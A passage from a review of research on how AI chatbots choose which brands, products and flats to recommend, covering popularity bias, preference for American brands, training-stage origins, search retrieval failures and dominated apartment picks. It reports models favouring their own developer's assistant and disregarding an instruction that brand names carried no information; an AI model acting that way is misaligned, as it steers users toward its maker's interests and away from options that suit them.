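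Chen and Koudas then told the models that the names had been assigned at random and carried no information. GPT-5.4 nano still put the same profile in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. For the Gemini model, the gap was 18 points. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) likewise finds that simple instructions often fail to override a model's preference for particular sources. Both of Chen and Koudas's models are small, and larger ones may follow such an instruction better.

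Models associate some attributes with types of brand more than with particular names. In *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024), models tended to link negative attributes with local brands. The pattern largely persisted when the phrases "global brand" and "local brand" replaced the names, so it can't be due only to models having seen some names more often.

### Popular brands in ordinary answers

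Monaco and colleagues also measured which brands models name when the prompt lists no options. They turned 80 common Italian web searches into questions about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. They asked each question on its own and after each of three short descriptions of a buyer, running each version ten times with search on and ten with search off. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Perplexity gave 19,200 answers in total.

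For each brand, they compared the share of answers that mentioned it with v, the number of Google searches for its name in Italy per month:

mention rate = a + b × log₁₀(1 + v)

On average, a brand that people searched for ten times as often as another got 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers with the systems' search off and 0.89 more with it on, a difference of 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.07). The most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the system and on whether the researchers counted mentions or links to the brand's site.

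Web search didn't reduce popularity bias overall, but it had opposite effects in different sectors. In insurance, Perplexity almost never named a company with search off, and its slope rose from 0.06 to 0.97 with search on. In sport, Perplexity's slope fell from 0.79 to 0.45. Gemini searched in only 44% of the runs in which it could. Its slope was flatter in those runs than with search off (0.95 against 1.34), but this may reflect the kinds of questions that triggered a search.

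Search can also reinforce the model's existing knowledge. In travel, 45% of GPT-5.5's mentions of the most popular brands were of names included in its first search query, before any results came back. For the least popular brands, the share was 7%. Describing the buyer helped slightly, lowering the slope from 0.98 to between 0.80 and 0.89.

The sample excludes brands that the systems never mentioned, which matter most for a study of omissions. Each of the 1,176 brands included had at least five mentions from at least one system, across the 1,600 answers that system gave about the sector.

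Adding less popular brands could make the inequality look much worse. Suppose the top fifth of brands appear 1.8 times as often as the average brand, and the next fifth 1.1 times. If the researchers doubled the number of brands by adding less popular ones that no system named, the average would halve. The old top two-fifths would become the new top fifth and would appear 2.9 times as often as the new average.

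However, the systems spread their mentions across brands far more evenly than people spread their searches. Among brands with a known website, a brand with ten times as many searches as another had a mention rate that was higher by only about half the average rate. If mentions were proportional to searches, its rate would have been ten times as high. The link between searches and mentions also doesn't show that models favour fame itself, because popular brands may offer better products or serve more kinds of customer.

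### American brands and the models' own makers

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models also favour brands from particular countries in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*. Their test, ChoiceEval, contains 2,070 questions on ten topics, written for nine kinds of consumer, such as those on a budget or those who care about the environment. They ran it in English from Sweden in March 2025 on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all three.

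Averaged over the ten topics, each model's most frequent choice appeared among the first five recommendations in 70% to 76% of answers. Tesla appeared in about nine in ten answers about electric cars, whatever kind of consumer the question was for.

To compare regions, Rienecker and colleagues counted the recommendations from each and calculated

log((n_US + 0.5) / (n_Europe + 0.5))

They added 0.5 to each count so that the formula still works when a region has no recommendations. Averaging the results over the nine kinds of consumer and undoing the logarithm gives the number of American recommendations for each European one:

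| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Running shoes | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Universities | 11.7 | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| Cities for a weekend away | 47 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

Rienecker and colleagues conclude that the two American models strongly favour American options and that the Chinese model, DeepSeek, does so less. The table supports this for three topics, but DeepSeek favoured American universities more than either American model did. Because the study includes only one Chinese model, we also can't separate the effect of the developer's nationality from that of other differences between the models. Rienecker and colleagues write that the American models' ratios approach or exceed seven to one in every comparison, but their own figures for electric cars and running shoes contradict this.

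ChoiceEval doesn't hold quality equal, so the researchers checked some results against outside rankings. The check is fairly persuasive for universities, because the top ten of the QS ranking for 2025 had five European and four American institutions. It is weak for weekend trips, where they used the cities that attract the most international visitors. A person asking in English about a weekend away may well live in America. That guess would still serve a Swede badly, and a model could avoid it by asking where the person lives. (Four of the seven authors work at a company called Stupid Human.)

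In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found that models favoured their own developer's AI assistant, but not all of its other products. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other developers' models. But Google's models recommended Google search and the Chrome browser less often than other developers' models did.

### When in training the preference appears

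Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and, in separate conversations, to recommend some brands and then pick one. In 26 categories, the models' most common pick differed from the brand they most often named. For running shoes, the most common answer was Nike when models named a brand and Brooks when they picked one. The most common answer likewise changed from Chrome to Firefox and from Walmart to Aldi.

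This is compatible with the evidence of popularity bias. The brand a model named first appeared in its list of recommendations 83% of the time, but was the final pick only 31% of the time. Being well known may help a brand get onto the list without making it the final pick. Brooks, Firefox and Aldi are also well known, so a switch to them doesn't help a brand the models don't know.

To find out when these preferences arise, Parikh used three open models, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model first learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers to requests. Next, preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better, to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

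The recommended brands already had some advantage after the first stage. When Parikh gave that version of Tulu the start of a sentence recommending a good web browser, it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. When the sentence began "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10.

Parikh then showed every copy the same short lists and calculated how likely it was to choose the 102 models' usual pick over the brand they usually named. Across the 26 categories, the probability was 54% to 63% after the first stage and 52% to 58% after the second. Preference optimisation raised it by 24 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B, 11 for Tulu and 16 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The last stage changed it little.

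The preference data contained almost no brand recommendations from which the models could have learned this. Among 260,000 pairs for OLMo 3, Parikh found only four answers to requests for advice in these categories that put the usual pick first, three of them preferred and one rejected. The change extended beyond brands. When OLMo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, its probability of answering pesto rose from 5% after the first stage to 67% after preference optimisation, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

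Parikh suspects that the models pick up the brand preferences of other AI models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu, and preference optimisation shifted Tulu 8 points towards brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). A similar test on OLMo, which has no single judge, found no clear shift. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model, and Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers.

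The timing is also a little uncertain, because when Parikh sampled actual answers from OLMo 3 7B, its picks didn't change until reinforcement learning. All three open models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. If the general finding holds, more web coverage could make a small brand familiar to a model without making the model recommend it.

### Is a known name a good reason to choose?

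Some older evidence suggests that language models favour popular options less than other recommenders do. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, gave models the films a person had watched and asked for ten more. They measured popularity bias as

average of log(ratings) for recommended films − average of log(ratings) for films the person watched

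where "ratings" is the number of people who had rated a film. Zero means that the recommendations are about as popular as the person's usual choices. Early Claude and GPT models scored between 0.38 and 0.68. Two conventional systems, which compare people's viewing histories, scored 0.63 and 0.96. A score of 0.38 means that the recommended films typically had about 1.5 times as many ratings as the watched ones, and 0.96 means about 2.6 times as many.

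(Chu and Hou's summary of earlier research gets this backwards, and lists the study as finding more popularity bias in language models.)

The lower scores came with much worse recommendations. The language models' ten recommendations included at least one film that the researchers had held back from the person's history for only 5% to 8% of people, compared with 28% and 41% for the conventional systems. The comparison was uneven, because the conventional systems also had data on everyone else's viewing. Telling the language models to avoid blockbusters made their recommendations less popular than the person's usual films, but also less accurate. All these models are long out of date, and film recommendations based on a viewing history are quite different from shopping advice.

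Lichtenberg and colleagues' definition of bias is more useful today than their scores. They argue that a system can recommend popular items more often without being biased if those items are more relevant to the user. By that standard, the slope in Monaco and colleagues' data doesn't prove bias, because nobody measured which brands suited the person asking.

A known name can also be evidence of quality when two descriptions match, so a model that always recommends it is not necessarily at fault. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands are often more trusted and have better quality control. Suppose that 90% of products from established makers live up to their descriptions, compared with 85% from unknown makers. If two moisturisers have identical descriptions, the established one is more likely to live up to its description, and a careful adviser would have recommended it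 in all 670 of Chu and Hou's trials.

The amount of quality a model gives up to keep the known name is a better test of whether its preference is a fault. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini usually chose the other product when it was rated a tenth of a star higher, which seems reasonable. Claude still chose the known name more than half the time when the other product had the largest rating advantage in the experiment, which is harder to defend unless a shopper has good reason to distrust the ratings.

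Two other results count against the idea that models use names as sensible evidence. First, in Chen and Koudas's experiment, names still had a large influence after the prompt said they were random, when they should have had none. Second, one sentence about a trial that never took place usually outweighed a known name, even though a known name should be most valuable as protection against false claims. The argument that a known name indicates quality is also weaker for products that are the same by design, such as a branded drug and its generic equivalent.

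Even a sensible tie-break can be bad for the market. One shopper loses almost nothing by getting CeraVe instead of an equally good cream from an unknown company. But if models always break the tie the same way for millions of shoppers, the unknown company makes no sales from those recommendations. It then gets fewer of the customers and reviews that might have led the next model to recommend it.

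## At which step does a suitable option drop out?

Suppose the owner of a small firm in Lyon asks a chatbot for payroll software, and the reply omits a good French product. The model may never have learned that the product exists. It may have learned about the product but not mention it in response to this question. The search may have returned no page that mentions the product. Or the product may have appeared in the search results, but the model recommended others.

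The answer looks the same in all four cases, so an auditor has to change something and see whether the product appears.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the option | Turn search off and give strong hints, or ask about the option by name | The model still can't name or describe it |
| The model knows it but doesn't bring it up | Ask an open question, then ask again with hints or with the option on a list | It appears only with the hints or the list |
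| Search doesn't return it | Record the search results, then switch to another search engine | It is missing from the first results and appears with the second engine |
| The model finds it and passes over it | Put the option and its details in the prompt, next to its rivals | The model still chooses the rivals |

With search on, an option fails to come up at all only if the model's memory and the search both miss it.

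An option's absence also needs no explanation if the option doesn't suit the question. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, for example, scores the clothing chain H&M on a question about quick grocery delivery, because both fall under e-commerce.

### Stored but not recalled

The best evidence for separating the first two causes comes from a study of general knowledge, not shopping. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the missing name and having it finish the sentence, or by asking a question after the same text. It checked recall by asking four questions without the text. Two of these asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model might know where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig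 at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without extra time to reason, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63% of the obscure ones and 85% of the popular ones.

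Most models also did worse on reverse questions, unless the question listed the answer among several choices. A shopping request is a kind of reverse question, because the shopper describes a need and the model has to name a product.

The definitions somewhat widen the gap between stored and known facts, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two storage tests, but as known only if it passed all four recall questions. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) still supports the basic distinction. It found that a correct answer can be among a model's unlikely continuations, and that reinforcement learning can make the model give that answer reliably without teaching it anything new.

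These results don't fully apply to small businesses. Wikipedia has no article on most cafés or regional payroll firms, so models have probably stored far less about them. Unlike a factual question, a request for a jacket also has dozens of right answers, so a model can be able to recall L.L.Bean and still recommend Patagonia instead.

### The same five drills every time

Malthouse and colleagues looked for this problem among brands. They repeated their hiking jacket test on cordless drills, coffee makers, cat food and cruises, with search off and most competitors listed beforehand, for 1,200 lists in all. The brands that never appeared included Craftsman and Black+Decker for drills, Braun and Philips for coffee makers, Freshpet for cat food, and Virgin Voyages and Regent Seven Seas for cruises.

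These zeros partly reflect the five-name limit. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi took all five places in every drill list, and the same thing happened with cat food. The results don't show whether Craftsman was the models' sixth choice every time or their fiftieth. Asking for ten names would have been an easy way to find out.

Malthouse and colleagues report only a weak link between recommendations and conventional popularity, which they measured with BrandZ's salience score. That score is available only for the leading brands. Among cruise lines, the two with the highest scores, Carnival (177) and Royal Caribbean (162), were also among the most prominent recommendations. But Viking, with a score of 70, appeared in every list, while Disney, with 111, hardly appeared. The other categories showed little pattern. For drills and jackets, the models seemed to recommend expensive brands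 such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx over mass-market ones such as Craftsman and Eddie Bauer.

A different measure, Google search interest, had a much stronger link to how prominently the models recommended a brand (a correlation of 0.63 with the square root of the brand's mean reciprocal rank). It also predicted prominence better than advertising, news coverage, online discussion or Wikipedia views when all five were analyzed together, and advertising added almost nothing.

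Monaco and colleagues, who did find that models name popular brands more often, also used Google searches, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Salience scores may also be a poor test, because comparing only well-known brands tends to hide a correlation. Some of the scores are also old (those for drills date from 2022).

### Does the hint give the answer away?

Malthouse and colleagues use the term "probes" for prompts that borrow a brand's own marketing wording. With these prompts, Craftsman appeared in 81.3% of lists and L.L.Bean in 88.5%. The models evidently contained information about both brands and associated each name with something in the wording.

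But a specific enough hint gives the answer away. Someone who has never driven a BMW may still recognise "the ultimate driving machine". Similarly, a model could link L.L.Bean to a phrase from its catalogue while having little information about how its jackets perform in the rain. The 88.5% would then reflect recall of marketing, which is no reason to recommend the jacket. Malthouse and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that the probes don't establish that a model's information about a brand is complete or accurate.

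This objection weakens the claim that the models failed to bring up a suitable option. The realistic buyer descriptions are better evidence for that claim. Craftsman rose from zero to 35.4% with them, which suggests that the short request had left out information the models could use. But L.L.Bean stayed rare, at 5.4%, even though one of the buyers, a teacher who wanted a tough, affordable jacket for field trips, sounds like the brand's target customer.

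The models may not have recalled L.L.Bean, or they may associate the name with jackets but rate other brands higher for this teacher. With search off, there is no list of candidates to inspect, so the recommendations alone don't show which explanation is right.

A multiple-choice version would help show whether the models fail to recall a brand or recall it but rank others higher. An auditor could give the models the teacher's request with ten jacket brands, including L.L.Bean, and ask for the best five. If the models now often chose L.L.Bean, the original problem was probably recall. If they still rarely chose it, they were ranking other brands higher.

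The probes also need a control. The auditor could start with a hint that fits many brands and add one detail at a time. L.L.Bean's appearance would mean much more if the hint still fit five or six brands than if it fit no other. Malthouse and colleagues wrote their probes by hand for two brands, chosen because both had scored zero, and say the method needs testing on a larger random selection.

### Following 533 brands through a search

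With search on, an auditor can see part of what the model had to work with. In their audit of 215 prompts and about 37,000 runs, *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes*, Jack and colleagues recorded the searches as well as the answers. They mainly used GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at low and high reasoning effort. For each run, they took every brand in their 533-brand catalogue that belonged to the relevant sector and placed it at one of four stages:

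1. Not retrieved: the brand is absent from the model's search queries, from the web addresses, titles and snippets that came back, and from the answer.
2. Retrieved but not mentioned: it is somewhere in the search record but not in the answer.
3. Mentioned but not recommended: it is in the answer, but the two language models that read the answer didn't both count it as a recommendation.
4. Recommended: both did.

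They also divided the brands into five tiers of prominence.

| Tier | Examples | Surfaced in a relevant query | Surfaced at least once in the audit | Recommended, of the cases where it surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce, HubSpot | 77% | 100% | 25–41% |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive, Gusto | 60% | 100% | 37–52% |
| Mid-market | Copper, Sentry | 23% | 88% | 34–40% |
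| Specialists | Logz.io, Wrike | 8% | 52% | 25–36% |
| Regional | Pennylane, BrightPay | 3% | 48% | 13–26% |

(The 77% to 3% column is for Claude Sonnet at high effort. The ranges in the last column cover the four main configurations.)

Every category leader surfaced somewhere, but the models recommended leaders in only 25% to 41% of the cases where those leaders surfaced. About half of the specialist and regional brands never surfaced at all, but specialists that surfaced were recommended almost as often as leaders. Jack and colleagues conclude that leaders need to work on being recommended once they surface, while small brands need to work on surfacing in the first place. They work at Unusual, a company whose business is marketing to AI, so this is also advice to potential customers.

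The leaders' rate is not as bad as it sounds. On a subset of 50 prompts, GPT-5.4 mini named 7.7 brands per answer and recommended 3.3, so it didn't recommend most of the brands it named. The specialists' rate may overstate how well they do, because a niche product probably comes up mainly when it suits the question, while Salesforce comes up whether it fits or not.

A companion paper, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,179 pairings of a prompt and a category leader in which neither provider's model usually recommended the leader. In 76.8% of them, the leader most often dropped out at the "not retrieved" stage with both models. So when both models leave out a leader, the usual reason is still that it never came up. The 25% to 41% figure doesn't capture this because it counts only cases where the leader came up.

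The companion paper also reports that the two providers lose a brand at the same stage 95.1% of the time when neither recommends it. This is much less impressive than it looks. About 96% of each provider's losses are at the first stage, so 93.0% agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, is

(0.951 − 0.930) / (1 − 0.930) ≈ 0.3

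Among the 450 cases where at least one provider lost the brand at a later stage, the two agreed only 14.9% of the time.

### Who belongs in the bottom tiers?

Jack and colleagues took most of the top two tiers from the software review site G2 and the research firm Gartner, and the mid-market tier from the company database Crunchbase. Where no such list existed, mainly for specialists, a language model drafted one and people reviewed it. A list drafted this way may overrepresent brands that appear in the model's training data, which would make small brands look easier to find than they are. The effect seems small, since the roughly 320 hand-curated brands gave shares within two percentage points of the originals.

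The source of the specialist tier is a bigger worry. The tier drew on startups that went through the accelerator Y Combinator between 2023 and 2025. Some of these would be too new to feature much in a model's training data, and a buyer might have good reasons to avoid a payroll provider founded last year. Regional brands can also be unsuitable, because the audit counts a brand as relevant if it shares the prompt's sector. The French company Pennylane can therefore count as missing from an answer meant for a British buyer. Jack and colleagues note that regional brands surfaced much more often when the prompt named their region. The finding that about half the brands never surface is specific to this catalogue, and some of those brands weren't suitable options in the first place.

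The stages show where a brand disappeared, but not why. The model may have learned nothing about a brand lost at the first stage, or it may have learned about the brand but not produced its name, and in either case the search missed it too. Or the brand may have been on a page the model processed, since the researchers recorded only snippets, not full pages. A brand lost at the second stage may have been irrelevant, or the list may have been full. Jack and colleagues acknowledge this and add that proving a cause would take an experiment, such as placing articles about some small brands and comparing those brands with others left alone.

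### Two ways into the answer

A model can still recommend a brand from memory when its search misses it. In the companion paper, brands that appeared nowhere in the search record made up 8% to 12% of recommendations for GPT-5.4, 21% to 29% for GPT-5.4 mini, and 43% to 52% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus models. Search alone therefore can't explain why a brand is missing from Claude's answers.

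These shares are approximate. They are too high if the brand came from the text of a page that nobody recorded, and too low if the brand came from the model's training data but also happened to appear in the search results.

The search record also includes the model's own queries, which can draw on its memory too. In a sample of GPT-5.4 mini runs, 60% to 71% of the queries that named a brand were in the first batch, before any results had come back. Those names must have come from the prompt or the model's memory, as with the popular travel brands that GPT-5.5 wrote into its first queries. Jack and colleagues read the early brand queries as a sign that the model relies on search, but they look more like a sign that it doesn't.

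Switching search engines tests more directly what search excludes. Jack and colleagues replaced the models' built-in search with Exa, which matches pages by meaning, and with Brave, a conventional keyword engine. Of the specialist brands that appeared in this comparison, 60% did so only with Exa or Brave, compared with 14% of category leaders. The comparison favours the outside engines because there were two of them, and each gave a brand another chance to appear. Even so, the large gap between specialists and leaders suggests that built-in search is one reason small brands go missing.

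Larger models helped only a little. GPT-5.5 named 16.4 brands per answer, about twice as many as GPT-5.4 mini, but specialist and regional brands still dropped out at the first stage in about 96% to 99% of cases. Small brands surfaced about as rarely in 750 simulated four-turn conversations, where the simulated buyer mostly asked follow-up questions about brands from the first answer. The same Claude model always played the buyer, and a real shopper who asks "what else is there?" might find more small brands.

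Sometimes the model doesn't search at all. Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 for recommendations in 42 product categories with web search available, and it never searched. This was only a spot check of very short questions, but a small company's new website would make no difference to the answers to such questions.

### Listing forty cars before choosing one

If models mainly fail to generate good options, making them list many first should improve their advice. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) tested this with requests posted on Reddit in early 2019. It compared the model's choice with reference products named in the replies to each post.

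They separate two quantities. Coverage is the share of requests for which the model's list contains at least one reference product. Selection is how often the model then chooses a reference product, given that one is on the list. If the model has to choose from its own list,

agreement = coverage × selection

Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, produced three lists of 20 options for each request. The researchers merged the lists, removed duplicates and kept up to 40 options. The model then chose one option from the merged list, and did this three times. In a separate test, it answered the same requests directly.

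| | Cars | Laptops | Headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with 10 options | 59.6% | 85.8% | 49.0% |
| Coverage with 40 options | 76.6% | 95.5% | 57.1% |
| Selection when covered | 26.5% | 47.0% | 39.3% |
| Agreement after listing | 20.3% | 44.9% | 22.4% |
| Agreement when asked directly | 25.3% | 28.0% | 22.4% |

For cars, the list included a reference product 76.6% of the time, but agreement fell from 25.3% to 20.3%. The 95% interval for the change runs from −10.9 to +0.8 points, so listing may have lowered agreement or made no difference, but it is unlikely to have raised it much. Taking the first name on the model's own list would have given 25.1% agreement.

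Hallak and colleagues attribute most of the large apparent gain for laptops to their own software, which often failed to find the product name in a direct answer but could always read a numbered choice from a list. For the 122 requests where the software could read every direct answer, the gain was 1.4 points, with an interval from −9.6 to 12.3.

GPT-5.4, a newer model, gave a similar result for cars. It had coverage of 80.7% and selection of 30.9%, which multiply to 24.9%. On a larger set of 800 car requests, it scored 24.8% when asked directly.

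A longer list can only raise coverage, but it also gives each option more competition. With the listing step, models seem to have named reference cars they would otherwise have left out, but then chosen other cars. Parikh found something similar with brands. When a model's most obvious brand was on its list of recommendations, that brand came first 60% of the time, but the model picked it only 37% of the time. Picking at random from the list would have given 30%.

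Coverage can still be the main problem for specialised requests. On 194 questions from a Stack Exchange forum about computer hardware, only 18.6% of Llama-70B's 40-option sets included a specific product that a reply had endorsed.

### Why was the car not on the list?

Hallak and colleagues also looked for signs that the model had partly recalled the missing cars. They measured how likely Llama-70B was to write a car's name, with and without the user's request in the prompt. For a name of T tokens, the score is

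ℓ(name | prompt) = (1/T) × Σ log P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

The lift is the score with the request minus the score without it. If a request for a cheap six-seater makes "Honda Odyssey" more likely, the lift is positive.

Of 69 reference cars that the model had left off its list, 28 had a positive lift, meaning that the request made their names more likely, though not likely enough to reach the top 40. This fits the idea that the model has information about some options but doesn't list them. The request didn't make the other 41 names more likely, perhaps because the cars were a poor fit or because the model had little information about them. The evidence is only suggestive, since the two tests used different prompts and possibly different copies of the model. A name can also be likely even if the model has no useful information about the car.

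### Was passing over it a mistake?

A reference product is any product that somebody mentioned in a reply, so it may not be good advice. In a larger set of car requests, 82% of the top reference products came from a single comment. When Hallak and colleagues checked the headphone references against the original comments, 52 of 197 were clear endorsements of a specific product, and 71 were fragments or not products at all.

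Six models also compared their own car recommendation with one from the forum, without being told the source of either. They chose the forum's car whichever was shown first in only 1.9% to 6.5% of cases. This could mean that their original picks were better, or that they overlook the same things when comparing cars as when recommending them. Low agreement with the forum is therefore weak evidence that a model passed over a suitable car.

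A smaller test by Hallak and colleagues comes closer to showing real mistakes. They took 500 product searches from a public dataset that labels how well each product matches the search. For each search, they gave the models one exact match and three irrelevant products. Claude Opus missed the exact match 26.4% of the time and GPT-5.4 missed it 29.8% of the time, compared with 75% for random guessing. The true error rates are probably lower, because some misses come from wrong labels, product titles that the researchers had cut short, or answers that their software couldn't read. The saved data don't show how many. The remaining misses can't be due to a failed search or to the model not knowing that the product exists, because the exact match was in every prompt.

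## What do the omissions cost the person asking?

A missing flat costs the renter something only if it was better for them than the flats on the list, which often depends on how they weigh rent against travel. Strict dominance picks out the cases where that makes no difference. Here are three invented one-bedroom flats, all within the renter's limits:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
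| A | $3,200 | 38 minutes |
| B | $2,700 | 32 minutes |
| C | $2,400 | 44 minutes |

Suppose an extra minute of commuting bothers the renter as much as paying v dollars more a month. The full cost of a flat is then

rent + v × commute

Flat A costs 500 + 6v more than flat B. That is positive for any v of zero or more, so B is better however much the renter minds commuting. A renter who takes A because the chatbot omitted B pays an extra $6,000 a year and has a longer journey. Flat C saves $300 compared with B but adds 12 minutes, so it is better than B only for someone whose v is below $25. Leaving out C may or may not be a mistake, depending on the renter.

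Lo's exact rule also allows for ties. Flat j′ strictly dominates flat j if

rent(j′) ≤ rent(j), commute(j′) ≤ commute(j) and bedrooms(j′) ≥ bedrooms(j)

and at least one of the three differs. A flat that ties on commute and bedrooms and is a dollar cheaper therefore counts.

### 120 flats for each of 150 renters

For a housing study from September 2026, Lo took 3,885 real New York listings and calculated the public transport journey from each to three business districts. Lo then invented 150 renters, each with a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms, a maximum commute and one priority (rent, commute or location).

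Each renter got a pool of 120 listings. Forty met every limit, and the other 80 each broke exactly one, for example by being 5% to 20% over budget. The 40 always included every suitable flat that no other flat in the full inventory dominated, about 18 on average. The models saw each flat's address, rent, bedrooms and commute on a single line and had to recommend five.

Lo ran most of the study on GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, and repeated parts of it with OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The whole study took 9,945 calls, of which 9,601 gave a readable answer, and cost $57.

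These are Luna's results in the main experiment, with five flats drawn at random for comparison:

| How the list was made | Picks that broke a limit | Picks that another flat dominated | Rent gap | Commute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 39.0% | +$498 | −4.0 min |
| Model told to check every limit first | 1.6% | 39.1% | +$506 | −4.0 min |
| Code removes unsuitable flats first | 0% | 34.8% | +$467 | −4.0 min |
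| Random draw | 66.6% | 55.1% | +$261 | +10.2 min |

(The rent gap is the median rent of the suitable flats on the list, minus the median rent of the five best flats for that renter's priority. The commute gap works the same way.)

Luna almost never recommended a flat the renter couldn't take, and it invented no listings. Changing the renter's name or adding a housing voucher made almost no detectable difference. But for about two in five of its picks, the prompt included another suitable flat that was at least as good on all three features and better on at least one. The best such alternative was typically $900 a month cheaper (the median) and 3.5 minutes closer to work.

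That $900 applies only to the dominated picks and compares them with the best alternative, so it is close to a worst case. The mean saving on those picks was $945, which averages out to about $370 a month across all of Luna's picks, including the 61% that nothing dominated.

The other two models did little better. For the 60 renters common to all three models, the dominance rate was 37.6% for Luna, 39.4% for Sol and 34.3% for Claude, although a call to Claude cost about 45 times as much as one to Luna.

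### What the instructions changed

Lo first concluded that the models ignored people's priorities, but withdrew that conclusion because the analysis compared different renters against different benchmarks. In a second experiment, Lo kept the renter, the pool of flats and their order the same, changed one sentence of the request, and always measured the gap from the five cheapest suitable flats.

| Instruction to Luna | Median rent of picks | Median commute | Above the five cheapest |
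|---|---|---|---|
| Commute matters most, then rent | $3,280 | 12.9 min | $1,251 |
| Rent matters most, then commute | $2,634 | 25.2 min | $606 |
| Minimise rent, use commute only to break ties within $50 | $2,637 | 25.2 min | $611 |

Stating a priority clearly affects what Luna recommends. Asking for low rent instead of a short commute made its picks $646 a month cheaper. They were also about $1,600 below the average renter's budget, so price did factor into its recommendations.

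The remaining $606 could be a sensible compromise, since someone who says that rent matters most may still pay a bit more to avoid a miserable commute. The exact rule in the last row doesn't allow that compromise. Under it, the model should consider commute only when choosing between flats with nearly the same rent, yet Luna's picks got no cheaper.

An experiment can fail to find a difference because it has too little data, so Lo also ran an equivalence test. It checked whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lay within $50 of zero, the same amount as the rule's tie-break. The results for both models met this test. The rule changed the gap by +$3 for Luna (interval −$11 to +$18) and by +$2 for Claude, on 50 renters (interval −$1 to +$5).

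On a smaller set of 55 renters, Luna failed the test, with an interval of −$6 to +$54. A positive number means more expensive flats, so the interval allows for the rule having made the picks worse, rather than for the useful improvement Lo describes.

Using code to remove the unsuitable flats necessarily eliminated violations of the user's limits, but it lowered the dominance rate by only about four points. Most of the loss therefore arises when the model compares suitable flats with one another. Lo recommends letting code do the ranking too whenever the user's rule is exact. A few lines of code will correctly apply a rule such as "minimise rent and break ties within $50" every time.

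The models in the study had no sorting tool, and Lo lists testing them with one as future work. A chatbot that writes and runs its own code might close much of the gap. The limit on answer length is probably not the main cause. The OpenAI models were limited to 2,200 tokens per answer, which may have left little room to work through 120 flats, but Claude had 6,000 and a similar gap ($593).

### Ten candidates or eighty

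Long lists make the task harder. Lo again used the exact rent rule and gave Luna pools that contained only suitable flats, always including the cheapest. The third column, which is not from Lo, gives the chance that five random picks would include the cheapest flat.

| Flats in the prompt | Luna's list includes the cheapest | Five random picks include it | Rent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7% | 50% | $111 |
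| 20 | 72.4% | 25% | $356 |
| 40 | 57.1% | 12.5% | $465 |
| 80 | 53.5% | 6.3% | $419 |

Some decline is unavoidable without a perfect sort, because it is much easier to include the cheapest flat when picking half of a list than when picking a sixteenth of it. Relative to chance, Luna did better on the long lists. It found the cheapest flat more than eight times as often as random picks would with 80 flats, but less than twice as often with ten. Even so, a renter with 80 flats to choose from would miss the cheapest one nearly half the time.

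Lo advises developers to keep the list short when a model has to rank it. This helps only if the method for choosing which flats to keep is reliable. If a search returned ten of the 80 flats at random, the cheapest would be among them one time in eight, and Luna would recommend it in about 12% of cases overall. When given all 80, Luna recommends it in 53.5% of cases. A short list helps if code has already sorted the flats by rent, but then the model has little ranking left to do.

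Nobody knows yet why the model misses cheap flats. A flat's position in the list might matter, the model might be bad at comparing many numbers, or it might rank the flats correctly and then write out the wrong ones. Lo didn't run the tests that would distinguish between these explanations.

### Is 39% a fact about chatbots?

The dominance rate depends heavily on the number of suitable flats in the prompt, because each extra one might beat a given pick. When Lo varied the pools for 80 of the renters, the rate ranged from 17.6% with 20 suitable flats to 51.1% with about 89. Lo acknowledges this dependence and warns against comparing dominance rates between studies that use different pools.

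The measure also penalises good second choices. Suppose a list contains a flat at $1,900 with a 20-minute commute and another at $1,950 with a 22-minute commute. The first dominates the second, so Lo's formula counts the second as a failure. But listing the second flat doesn't hurt the renter, who can see both and will want the second if somebody else has already taken the first.

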